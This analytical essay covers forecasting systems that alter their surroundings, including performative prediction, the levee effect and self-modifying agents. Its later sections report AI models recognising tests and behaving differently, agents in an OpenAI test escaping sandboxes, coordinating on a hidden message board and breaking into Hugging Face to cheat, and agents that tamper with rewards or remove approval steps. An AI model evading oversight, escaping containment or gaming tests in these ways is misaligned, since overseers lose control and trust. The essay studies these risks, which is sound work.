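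An owner who doesn't know the formula can find this number by publishing a forecast, waiting long enough to measure the actual rate, publishing that rate as the next forecast, and repeating. If the first forecast is 0, the next five are 0.7, 0.35, 0.525, 0.4375 and 0.481. Each is half as far from 0.467 as the one before.

Now suppose the controller reacts more strongly, so that the chance is 1.1 − 1.2p, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The correct forecast is 0.5, because publishing it makes the chance 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. But an owner who starts by publishing 0.4 will observe 0.62. Publishing 0.62 gives 0.356, and the next two revisions give 0.673 and 0.293. Each forecast is 1.2 times as far from 0.5 as the last. On the ninth revision the forecast reaches 1, and after that it alternates between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast.

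The owner's forecast started only 0.1 away from a correct one and moved further away because the owner corrected every error in full. If the owner had instead moved only halfway from the old forecast to the observed rate each time, the forecast would have gone from 0.4 to 0.51 and then to 0.499. So the way people revise a forecast can matter as much as whether a correct one exists.

The theorem doesn't apply to the contrary controller because its reaction changes abruptly at a forecast of 0.5. It makes a release whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and never otherwise, so no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The least bad choice is to publish 0.5 every time, although that forecast is always wrong too.

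Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never have this information. The theorem also assumes that the reaction is continuous and can't show that this is true of any real electorate or controller. Votes, for example, come in whole numbers. This matters a great deal when the forecast is yes or no, but little in a large town where one more vote in the forecast changes the result by about one vote, because some forecast will still be nearly right.

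*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) raises a more serious difficulty. It extends Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Using more data, which forecasters normally hope will help, can therefore remove the guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

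A correct forecast can also cause harm. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, they will hurry to withdraw theirs. The forecast will then come true, and a bank that might otherwise have survived could fail.

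### Retraining on the results

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *performative prediction*, in which people act on a model's predictions and so change the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, and the paper examines when repeated retraining stops changing the model.

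They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining it would give the same model back. Their main theorem is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

> ε < γ / β

The three symbols describe the world's reaction and the *loss*, which is the penalty for bad predictions.

- ε (epsilon) limits how strongly the world reacts. If the settings of two models differ by some distance, the patterns of data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between two patterns is the "earth mover's distance", which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other.
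- γ (gamma) is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model's settings change. If the curve is steep-sided, a small change in the data moves the best settings only a little.
- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. The cautious dam controller has an ε of 0.5, so re-forecasting must converge. The second controller has an ε of 1.2, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. A stable model may still exist in such cases, just as 0.5 was a correct forecast that the owner never reached.

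The theorem assumes that using the same model always produces the same pattern of data. A controller that learns from past forecasts breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The owner might publish 0.467 this year and be right, then publish it again next year and be wrong because the controller has changed how it reacts.

Stability is also no guarantee of a good result. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst one possible. The model has a single setting θ (theta), and using it produces data with the value z = εθ. The loss is

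> −βθz + γθ²/2

Substituting εθ for z gives (γ/2 − εβ)θ², the loss people experience when they use the model. The only stable setting is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so every other setting has a lower loss. Retraining converges as long as ε is less than γ/β. When ε is between these two limits, retraining therefore reliably leads to the model with the highest loss.

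For example, let β and γ be 1 and ε be 0.75, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. A negative loss is a gain. At θ = 1, the data have the value 0.75 and the gain is 0.25. The best setting for those data is θ = 0.75, which the developer expects to raise the gain to 0.28. But once people use the new model, the data shift to 0.56 and the gain falls to 0.14. Each retraining looks like an improvement on the latest data but lowers the gain once the data shift, and the gain eventually falls almost to zero.

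Miller and colleagues built this example to prove that this can happen, and it doesn't show how often it does. But hospitals face a similar problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The records will show a correct prediction, and a new model trained on them may learn to repeat it.

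By contrast, some models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A high estimate leads to extra care at home. If that care prevents the return, the prediction looks wrong even though people used it well.

Anyone who plans around a danger wants the forecast to help prevent it, so a forecast's accuracy after people have acted on it is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a forecast of one drowning a year leads the town to build a fence, and the drownings stop. The useful forecast is conditional, about what would happen without a fence, but building the fence removes the evidence that would show whether it was right.

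### AI models that recognise tests

A model can make a forecast wrong without seeing it. If people base the forecast on tests, the model only has to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

AI models are getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best.

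Smaller models that anyone can download do less well. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 such models beat chance, with a best score of 0.71. Some of this success came from recognizing the typical layout of a test question. When the researchers separated that layout from the question's purpose, the best score fell to 0.62 and some of the stronger models did no better than guessing.

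Overseers can't rely on a model's remarks to tell whether it suspects a test. Li and colleagues report that during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training in 2025, the rate at which it remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Later models did so less often. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified a test in 12.5 per cent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5 per cent. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

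Recognising a test matters for foresight only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they inserted reasoning about being evaluated. In those experiments, at least, awareness of a test was a cause of good behaviour.

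Nayan and colleagues found a less simple pattern when they gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Without an introduction, the models complied 18 per cent of the time on average. The rate fell to about 13 per cent when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to about 12 per cent when they were told the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's rate by 30 percentage points. These models may simply be more careful when their answers appear to matter, and don't seem to behave well only when they are being assessed.

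The kind of test a model suspects may also affect how it behaves. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think someone is testing their ability to follow instructions from models that think someone is testing their safety. It reports that models' remarks about being tested are only correlated with refusing a request, and that the correlation varies from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues add that a model might behave worse in a test because it can tell that its actions will have no real consequences.

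Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as a behaviour's rate in tests minus its rate in real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, below a limit of 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 per cent of real cases. They prove that an average over tests and real use can't reveal the differential. A model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

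If people knew the differential, they could correct for it as they would for a faulty water gauge. But to measure it, they have to observe the behaviour in real use, when the harm they wanted to foresee may already be happening. If a model hides the behaviour well, they may not be able to measure the differential even then.

The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's simulated deployments partly achieve this, since Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in them as in real conversations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant's use inside an AI company. On ordinary tasks, the best of the Claude models they tested could tell the imitation from real use only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

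But tasks that gave a model an opportunity to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real use did. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught. They think some suspicion from models may be unavoidable, because models rarely meet such high-stakes tasks in real use. So tests are likely to be least convincing to models when they involve the rare and serious dangers that people most need to foresee.

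Publishing the details of a test may make it less useful later. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models can learn about evaluations during training, and that this knowledge may make them behave more safely without mentioning it. A published description of a test could therefore enter a later model's training data and change how that model performs, much as the website changed what the controller did.

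Forecasters can sometimes predict a model's behaviour even when it suspects it is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks occur in tests and in real use, they should make the model equally suspicious in both, so the tests will still represent real behaviour fairly well. A model that behaves well whenever it might be in a test would also behave well in real use. This holds only until the model finds something that reliably distinguishes the two, such as a payment that actually arrives in a bank account.

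## When the system changes its surroundings

The dam's controller can make the town's plans fail even if it never uses a forecast. Suppose it follows its published rule for thirty years and never releases more than 600 cubic metres of water a second. Each large release also leaves some silt from the reservoir in the channel through the town. If the silt reduces the channel's capacity by 10 cubic metres a second every year, a channel that could carry 800 at the start can carry 600 after twenty years and only 500 after thirty. The next full release then sends 100 cubic metres a second into the streets, enough to cover a square kilometre to a depth of 36 centimetres in an hour.

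The owner's forecast of the controller stayed correct throughout. The controller's program had the same 100 and 600 in the thirtieth year as in the first, and nothing in it was meant to affect the banks. But the controller's releases weakened the banks, which were one of the barriers, so the planning argument's assumption of independence failed.

The silt made an accurate measurement outdated. A system can also change its surroundings by seeming so reliable that people move into danger, or by removing or bypassing a barrier.

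### Inputs that the system has shifted

Developers who test a machine-learning system usually assume that the cases it handles in use will follow the same pattern as the cases in the test, whatever the system does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine what happens when this is false. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They contrast it with change from outside. For example, if a program learned to predict car crashes from summer data, roads will still become snowy in winter whether or not anybody uses the program.

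Change from outside can be just as dangerous as change the system causes. A wetter climate could make the dam's spillway too small. But the town can study the weather separately from the controller, whereas the amount of silt depends on how often the controller opens the gate. Change that a system causes is also easy to miss in a small trial. Ten test releases would leave hardly any silt, and a news service that tries a new program on a thousand readers will not find out how it would affect a whole country.

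AI agents do not seem good at preparing for outside change either. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a simulated company's money for 132 months, and business conditions worsened around months 40 to 60. A human player had built up more than $150 million in cash during the first twenty months and survived the downturn. Most agents still had about the $15 million they started with, and most of the failures came during the downturn. Only one agent, which used the small model Qwen3.5-9B, built a comparable reserve. The benchmark did not test whether agents foresee changes they cause themselves, but there is little reason to expect them to do better at that.

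Krueger and colleagues were mainly interested in systems that benefit from the changes they cause. A program that recommends news can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting what readers will click. It can also raise its accuracy by making readers easier to predict, which its developers would consider cheating.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Some drift in the readership and its interests was therefore certain. The researchers compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best. Both methods used the same measure of success. Population-based training produced accurate programs sooner, but readers'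 interests also moved faster and further, and the readership usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in programs that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

Selecting whole programs by their later accuracy rewards them for making tomorrow's readers easier to predict. Ordinary training does not, because it corrects each prediction by its immediate result. The same difference appeared in a much simpler test, where a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. Guessing zero for both was most accurate at the current step, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs under ordinary training almost never exploited this, while large populations under selection often did. Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent it by moving programs between copies of the environment,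 so that none of them benefited from its own changes, but this did not work well in the news service.

The toy service shows that two systems with the same reward and the same environment can change that environment to different degrees because their developers trained them differently. A forecaster who knows only what the developers reward will miss this difference. The toy service can't show how strongly real recommendation programs change their readers.

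Agents have more opportunities to cause such effects, because they are designed to act on their surroundings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers shifting conditions especially difficult for agents because their own actions can create feedback loops, their stored information about the world goes out of date, and the outside software they depend on changes. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes the shifts that agents face as "cascading". A model that only labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next, but when an agent uses a tool, the result becomes part of the history it uses to choose its next action, so one misunderstanding can affect everything after it.

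### How small errors grow in a loop

Suppose a forecaster has to say whether the dam's gate will be open or shut on each of the next 100 days. The forecaster works from the gate's position on the day before and, given the true position, is wrong once in 1,000 days. Someone who can look at the gate every morning should expect 0.1 mistakes in 100 days. If the forecaster has to write all 100 forecasts today, each one starts from the forecast before it. A single mistake then reverses every later forecast until a second mistake happens to put things right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a case of this kind:

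> T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

T is the number of steps, and ε is the chance of a mistake when the previous answer is correct. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times the number expected for the forecaster who can look at the gate.

Something similar happens to a system that acts. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn a task by copying an expert, such as driving a car in a racing game. The program's choices determine what it meets next. A small steering error may take the car to a part of the road where the expert never drove, so the program has no example to copy and is likely to make another error. They proved that

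> J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the program's expected total cost over the task, J(π*) is the expert's, and ε is now the program's average chance, per step, of departing from what the expert would do. If ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001, or 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be at most 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

The square is easiest to understand from the worst case. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps adds up to 0.1. If all of it falls on the first step, the program goes wrong at once in one run out of ten. If it then never recovers and incurs a loss of 1 at every step, the average extra loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If a mistake is equally likely at every step and the program still never recovers, the average is about 4.9, because a later mistake affects fewer steps.

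The bound assumes that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, however disastrous the step is, and that the rules by which the surroundings respond stay the same throughout. Most importantly, ε is the error rate in situations that the *expert* gets into, which is roughly what developers measure when they test a driving program on recordings of good driving. The bound is only a ceiling, and many systems will do much better. It is uninformative for long tasks. At 1,000 steps with the same ε, T²ε is 1,000, which is already the highest possible total cost.

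A better learning method alone cannot remove this problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, every method has cases where the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the task's length.

The most useful further assumption is that mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the *program* gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 2, the extra cost is at most 0.2. If nobody can repair it, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again.

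They also describe a training method, DAgger, that aims for a low error rate of this second kind. The program acts, the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains again on all the examples so far. This is easy in a racing game, where a crash wastes only a few seconds. The dam's owner would need a good simulation, because training a controller this way on the real dam could flood the town.

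Language models have shown a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then presented the words one at a time and asked for the running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 steps even Qwen3-32B, the best in the first experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

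The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was due to the length of the conversation or to the earlier mistakes in it by creating conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers a history contained, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Much larger models were less affected by length, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

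The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the history also helped the models that don't reason. Many newer models reason first, so the effect may matter less now than it did in 2025. Adding up numbers is also far simpler than most work people give agents. But a test with a flawless history would have made the models with this weakness look more accurate than they were in use. Ross and Bagnell's bound describes this gap between the situations an expert reaches and those the program reaches on its own.

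### The levee effect

Protection can put people in danger. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that levees, the banks that keep a river off the land beside it, encourage people to build on that land. The homes stay dry in most years, but when a flood gets past the levee, it destroys homes that nobody would have built there otherwise. Geographers call this the *levee effect*.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees increased the rate of house-building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without levees. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

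Some invented figures show how this can cancel the benefit. Suppose 100 houses stand beside a river that floods them once in 20 years and does £50,000 of damage to each. The expected loss is £250,000 a year. A levee then reduces the floods to one in 100 years. Over the next decades the 100 houses become 300, and because the rare flood that gets over the levee is deep, it does £100,000 of damage to each. The town's expected loss rises to £300,000 a year, even though each household's falls from £2,500 to £1,000, and the town's losses now come all at once in a rare flood.

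The additional loss might be worth it, since 200 more families have somewhere to live. A levee can also help a district while harming some of the people in it. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports on a study of the Mississippi River system, where one district's levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

In the imaginary dam example, the controller's good behaviour can produce the danger. If it follows its rule for thirty years and nobody gets hurt, people will probably build closer to the river. A flood too large for any controller to hold back will then reach many more people than the safety case covered, since it included only those who lived there on the first day.

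People may rely on AI agents in the same way. Suppose a company lets an agent read its files for six months and sees no serious mistake, so it gives the agent permission to delete them. The agent may be as reliable as before, but a mistake that used to waste an hour can now destroy a year's work. The six months of good results are a poor guide to this risk because the agent couldn't delete anything then.

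Planners can foresee the levee effect in general terms and act on it. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* concludes that legislation has reversed the acceleration of floodplain development across the United States. The UC Davis researchers also suggest moving levees back from the river, building bypass channels, or removing some levees. The dam's owner can't do any of this alone, because only a planning authority can stop people building houses.

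### Getting around the barrier

Silt and house-building weaken protection slowly and by accident. Some AI agents can now look for ways around a barrier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes and tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of this.

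Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were mainly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many of the agents already had the right answer but had concluded, from public descriptions of the test, that the answer alone would not earn a pass. OpenAI's version did not include the extra check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing. Someone predicting the agents' behaviour from what the test actually rewarded would have seen no reason for them to continue.

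OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board and used it to discuss their tasks. Communication like this can make a barrier much less effective. Suppose 200 agents each have a 1 in 100 chance of finding a way out of their sandboxes. If they work alone, about two will get out. If they can share what they find, all 200 will get out whenever at least one succeeds, which has about an 87 per cent chance of happening (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that agents that appear safe in separate tests may be unsafe together. The sandboxes also relied on shared infrastructure, which exposed them to common-cause failure, like the radar and the telephone on one cable.

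OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired and rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, which also erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

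Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

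Like the accident at Cleveland Dam, the incident does not test the whole planning argument, because nobody had a correct forecast, but it is much stronger evidence about independence. The agents got around the isolation, and after the repair they got around it again within days. An engineer can estimate how often a siren will fail from the records of similar sirens, but only because a siren's failures are not deliberate. The sandbox's record against earlier, less capable agents would have been a poor guide to how long it would contain these agents.

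### Modelling the system and its surroundings together

The obvious reply to all three problems is that people defined the system too narrowly. If the dam's engineers had modelled the controller, the silt and the channel together, they would have forecast the flood in the streets as easily as the release.

This works for the silt. Engineers can measure how much each release leaves behind, work out when the channel will become too small, and plan to dredge it or lower the 600 before then. They do need to understand the loop, because water may move more slowly through a shallow channel and drop more silt there. If the yearly loss of capacity starts at 10 but grows by 5 per cent a year, the channel will be down to 600 after about 14 years instead of 20. But an engineer who missed this would find out in time from a yearly survey, because the change is slow and measurable.

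*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conditions for models whose use changes their data. Its *distribution map* is the rule that connects each possible model to the data its use will produce. Developers who know this map well enough can simulate as many rounds of use and retraining as they like without affecting anyone. Otherwise they must estimate the map from samples, and their estimate will contain errors. Finding the model with the best results is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it requires exploring the whole map.

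A silted channel is the result of every release so far, but the basic theory doesn't track the history of the surroundings. The dam's engineers would need one of the extended versions that Kehrenberg and colleagues mention, which do track history, and they would have to measure more.

People can sometimes control a loop without modelling all of it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews research on models that repeatedly train on text from other models, which can make them lose variety or degenerate in other ways. Adding new text written by people, or keeping the older real data, can stabilise the process. The town's yearly survey helps in a similar way because it adds information about the channel that does not depend on the owner's earlier forecasts.

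When people are part of the surroundings, a joint model has to include how they will respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Performative prediction assumes that people's behaviour changes smoothly as the model changes. Other theories start with what people want and work out what they will do to get it. Either approach could fail in the town. A council can abruptly add 300 houses with a single vote, and a family may move to the river for a reason the model leaves out, such as a grandmother living there.

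Modelling people works best when they respond often and mistakes do little harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a navigation app that sends everyone down the same quick road will cause a traffic jam there, but its developers can observe thousands of jams and adjust the app. Planners can't learn this way in a town that has one great flood in a century. The estimates of the levee effect help, but they average over many places and the laws in force at the time. If the council publishes its forecast of where people will build, some people will also react to the forecast.

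For an AI agent, the people in a joint model would include its overseers. To predict the Hugging Face incident, a model would have had to predict that one team at OpenAI would notice the message board in May and that the people in charge of the repair in July would not understand what the board meant. It would also have needed a list of the security weaknesses the agents would find. Several of these were new to everyone, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could have repaired them if they had been able to list them in advance. A joint model is therefore more practical if the agent can reach only a small part of the world, where people have some chance of knowing what is there.

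## When the system modifies itself

In the silting example, the controller followed its published rule for thirty years and only the river changed. Now suppose the owner wants the reservoir to stay lower and lets the controller retune its rule after every large storm. Each retuning lowers the level at which releases begin by 0.3 metres and raises the largest release by 5 per cent. After the fourth storm, releases begin at 98.8 metres, but the siren still sounds at 99, when the water is already in the riverbed. After the sixth, the largest release is 804 cubic metres a second (600 × 1.05⁶), more than the 800 the channel can carry.

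With ten large storms a year, this takes about seven months. The siren and the banks have not deteriorated, and they would still protect the town if the controller followed the rule that the engineers analysed. The fault tree still gives the right probability that the siren stays silent, but even a working siren now sounds too late. The controller has not malfunctioned either, since every retuning kept the reservoir lower, as the owner wanted. The planning argument fails here because its constancy premise is false.

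### What a system can change about itself

The controller changed two numbers in its program. A system can also change other parts of itself, and some of these changes are much harder for an inspector to notice.

- *Memory.* The controller records past storms and consults the records when it sets the gate.
- *Tools.* It writes a small program that estimates the inflow from the rainfall, and uses it again in later storms.
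- *Program.* It replaces the 100 and the 600, or rewrites the steps between reading the gauge and moving the gate.
- *Learning rule.* It changes the 5 per cent to 10. Its next release stays the same, but every later retuning is larger.
- *Goals.* It stops trying to keep the reservoir low and tries to sell as much electricity as possible.

An inspector who measured only releases would not notice a change to the learning rule until the next few storms. Changes to memory can be just as easy to miss in an agent built on a language model, because the model reads its notes together with its instructions. A note such as "always offer a refund" can then change the agent's behavior as a new line of code would, even though the code stays the same.

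*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) singles out one further kind of self-modification, a change to the procedure that decides which changes to accept. Suppose the controller has to ask the owner before it retunes itself. If it removes that step, the owner also loses control over all its later changes.

### The fixed-program defence

A defender of the planning argument can reply that the controller's real rule never changed. The rule was to start at 100 metres and 600 cubic metres a second and, after every large storm, to lower the first figure by 0.3 metres and raise the second by 5%. Anyone who knew this longer rule could have worked out on the first day that the siren would be too late after four storms.

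The same reply applies to every self-modifying program. A fixed program can store another program as data, carry out its instructions one at a time, and change those instructions when one of them requires it. Ordinary computers work this way, since the processor's circuits stay the same while the program sits in memory with the other data. A program that rewrites itself is therefore as determined as one that doesn't. If two copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs, including any random numbers, they will make the same changes to themselves.

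*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent by its *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of what the agent has done and observed. By this definition, a standard learning program follows a single policy throughout, even as it revises its estimate of the best action. Wang and colleagues likewise treat a learner that switches between learning rules as one map from histories to actions.

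The defence is correct, and it shows that self-modification doesn't give a machine any mysterious freedom. But a forecaster now has to consider whole histories, whereas the original rule depended only on the water level. Suppose the controller's next release depends on the sizes of the last twenty storms, and storms come in ten sizes. There are 10²⁰ possible histories, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. The owner also can't know which history will occur, because that depends on the weather or, for an AI agent, on what it will read from users and websites.

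*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) calls the control of deterministic systems a much easier problem and "theoretically solvable". Its example of an easy case is a static program for noughts and crosses, which people can verify by reading its code. The board has at most 19,683 arrangements (3⁹), so a checker could go through them all. A self-modifying program can be just as deterministic and still be far too complicated to check this way. Yampolskiy treats a superintelligence that keeps improving itself as the hardest case.

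### What no checking program can do

Since testing every history is impractical, the owner could instead try to write a program that reads the controller's code, including the part that does the retuning, and reports whether the controller will ever release more than 800. No such checker can work for all programs, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether it has the property.

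The reasoning is fairly simple for the dam.

1. Suppose there is a checker that can tell whether any given controller will ever release more than 800.
2. Take any program that doesn't touch the gate, and build a controller that runs this program to the end and then releases 900.
3. This controller will release more than 800 if the program eventually stops, and never if it runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

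Turing's proof uses the same trick as the contrary controller, with a program that asks whether it will stop and then does the opposite.

Rice's theorem still allows people to prove things about a particular program. Suppose the last instruction before the gate's motor is to release the smaller of the requested amount and 600. Then the controller provably never releases more than 600, even if it rewrites the rest of its program every night. The proof requires only that the controller can't rewrite or bypass that instruction, so an engineer would put it on a separate chip, or build a gate that can't open wide enough to release more than 600. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and the owner can refuse to run any controller that gets this answer.

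The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states. If it receives no new inputs and makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it cycles forever. In principle, a checker could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state, and get a definite answer. But a memory of only 300 bits, less than 38 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

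Engineers who verify real programs therefore rely on design features that make most of the program's states irrelevant to the proof, such as the last instruction that runs before a command reaches the motor. Self-modification threatens this method most when the system can change those features. An owner who wants both proofs and a learning controller must prevent the controller from changing the parts the proofs depend on.

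### Agents that keep their goals

The second defence is to predict a system's effects from its goal, which doesn't require anybody to read the code. Deep Blue's opponent could predict the outcome of the game because the program's goal was always to win. If a self-modifying agent also keeps its goal, people could predict roughly what it will bring about, however often it rewrites the rest of itself.

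The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. As Everitt and colleagues summarise the argument, a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too. An agent that considers changing its goal will judge the change by its current goal, and will usually find that the change makes that goal less likely to be achieved.

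Everitt and colleagues show that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They represent a goal as a utility function. Suppose the dam controller's function awards one point for every day the town stays dry and gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. A perfect future is then worth 10 points (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the controller operates the gate properly, the town stays dry on 99 per cent of days, which is worth 9.9 points. Now suppose the controller can edit its utility function so that every day scores one point, whether or not the town floods. After the edit, it would have no reason to operate the gate, and the town would stay dry on only half the days.

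The three types of agent in the paper calculate the value of this edit differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Points with the edit | Points without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 10 | 9.9 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | About 5.5 | 9.9 |

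The *hedonistic* agent makes the edit because it counts the points it will award itself afterwards. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting points, and could be hard to stop. The *ignorant* agent overlooks how the edit would affect its later actions. Making the edit and not making it look equally good to it, so it may make this edit, or any other harmful one, by accident. The *realistic* agent expects that the edit would make it neglect the gate, which would score badly by its present goal, so it leaves the goal alone.

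Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every later version will also choose the best actions by that goal. The agent can still change itself in other ways, such as rewriting itself to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only when they expect to gain from it. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that may choose either option when two are equally good.

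So Omohundro's argument works only for the realistic type, and even then only if the agent knows what each edit will do. A real agent could lose its goal through an ordinary programming mistake. The proof also doesn't rule out tampering with the information the goal depends on. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that keeps its original goal but alters the chess program to get a high reward without winning. Similarly, a dam controller whose goal is a low gauge reading might keep that goal and move the gauge.

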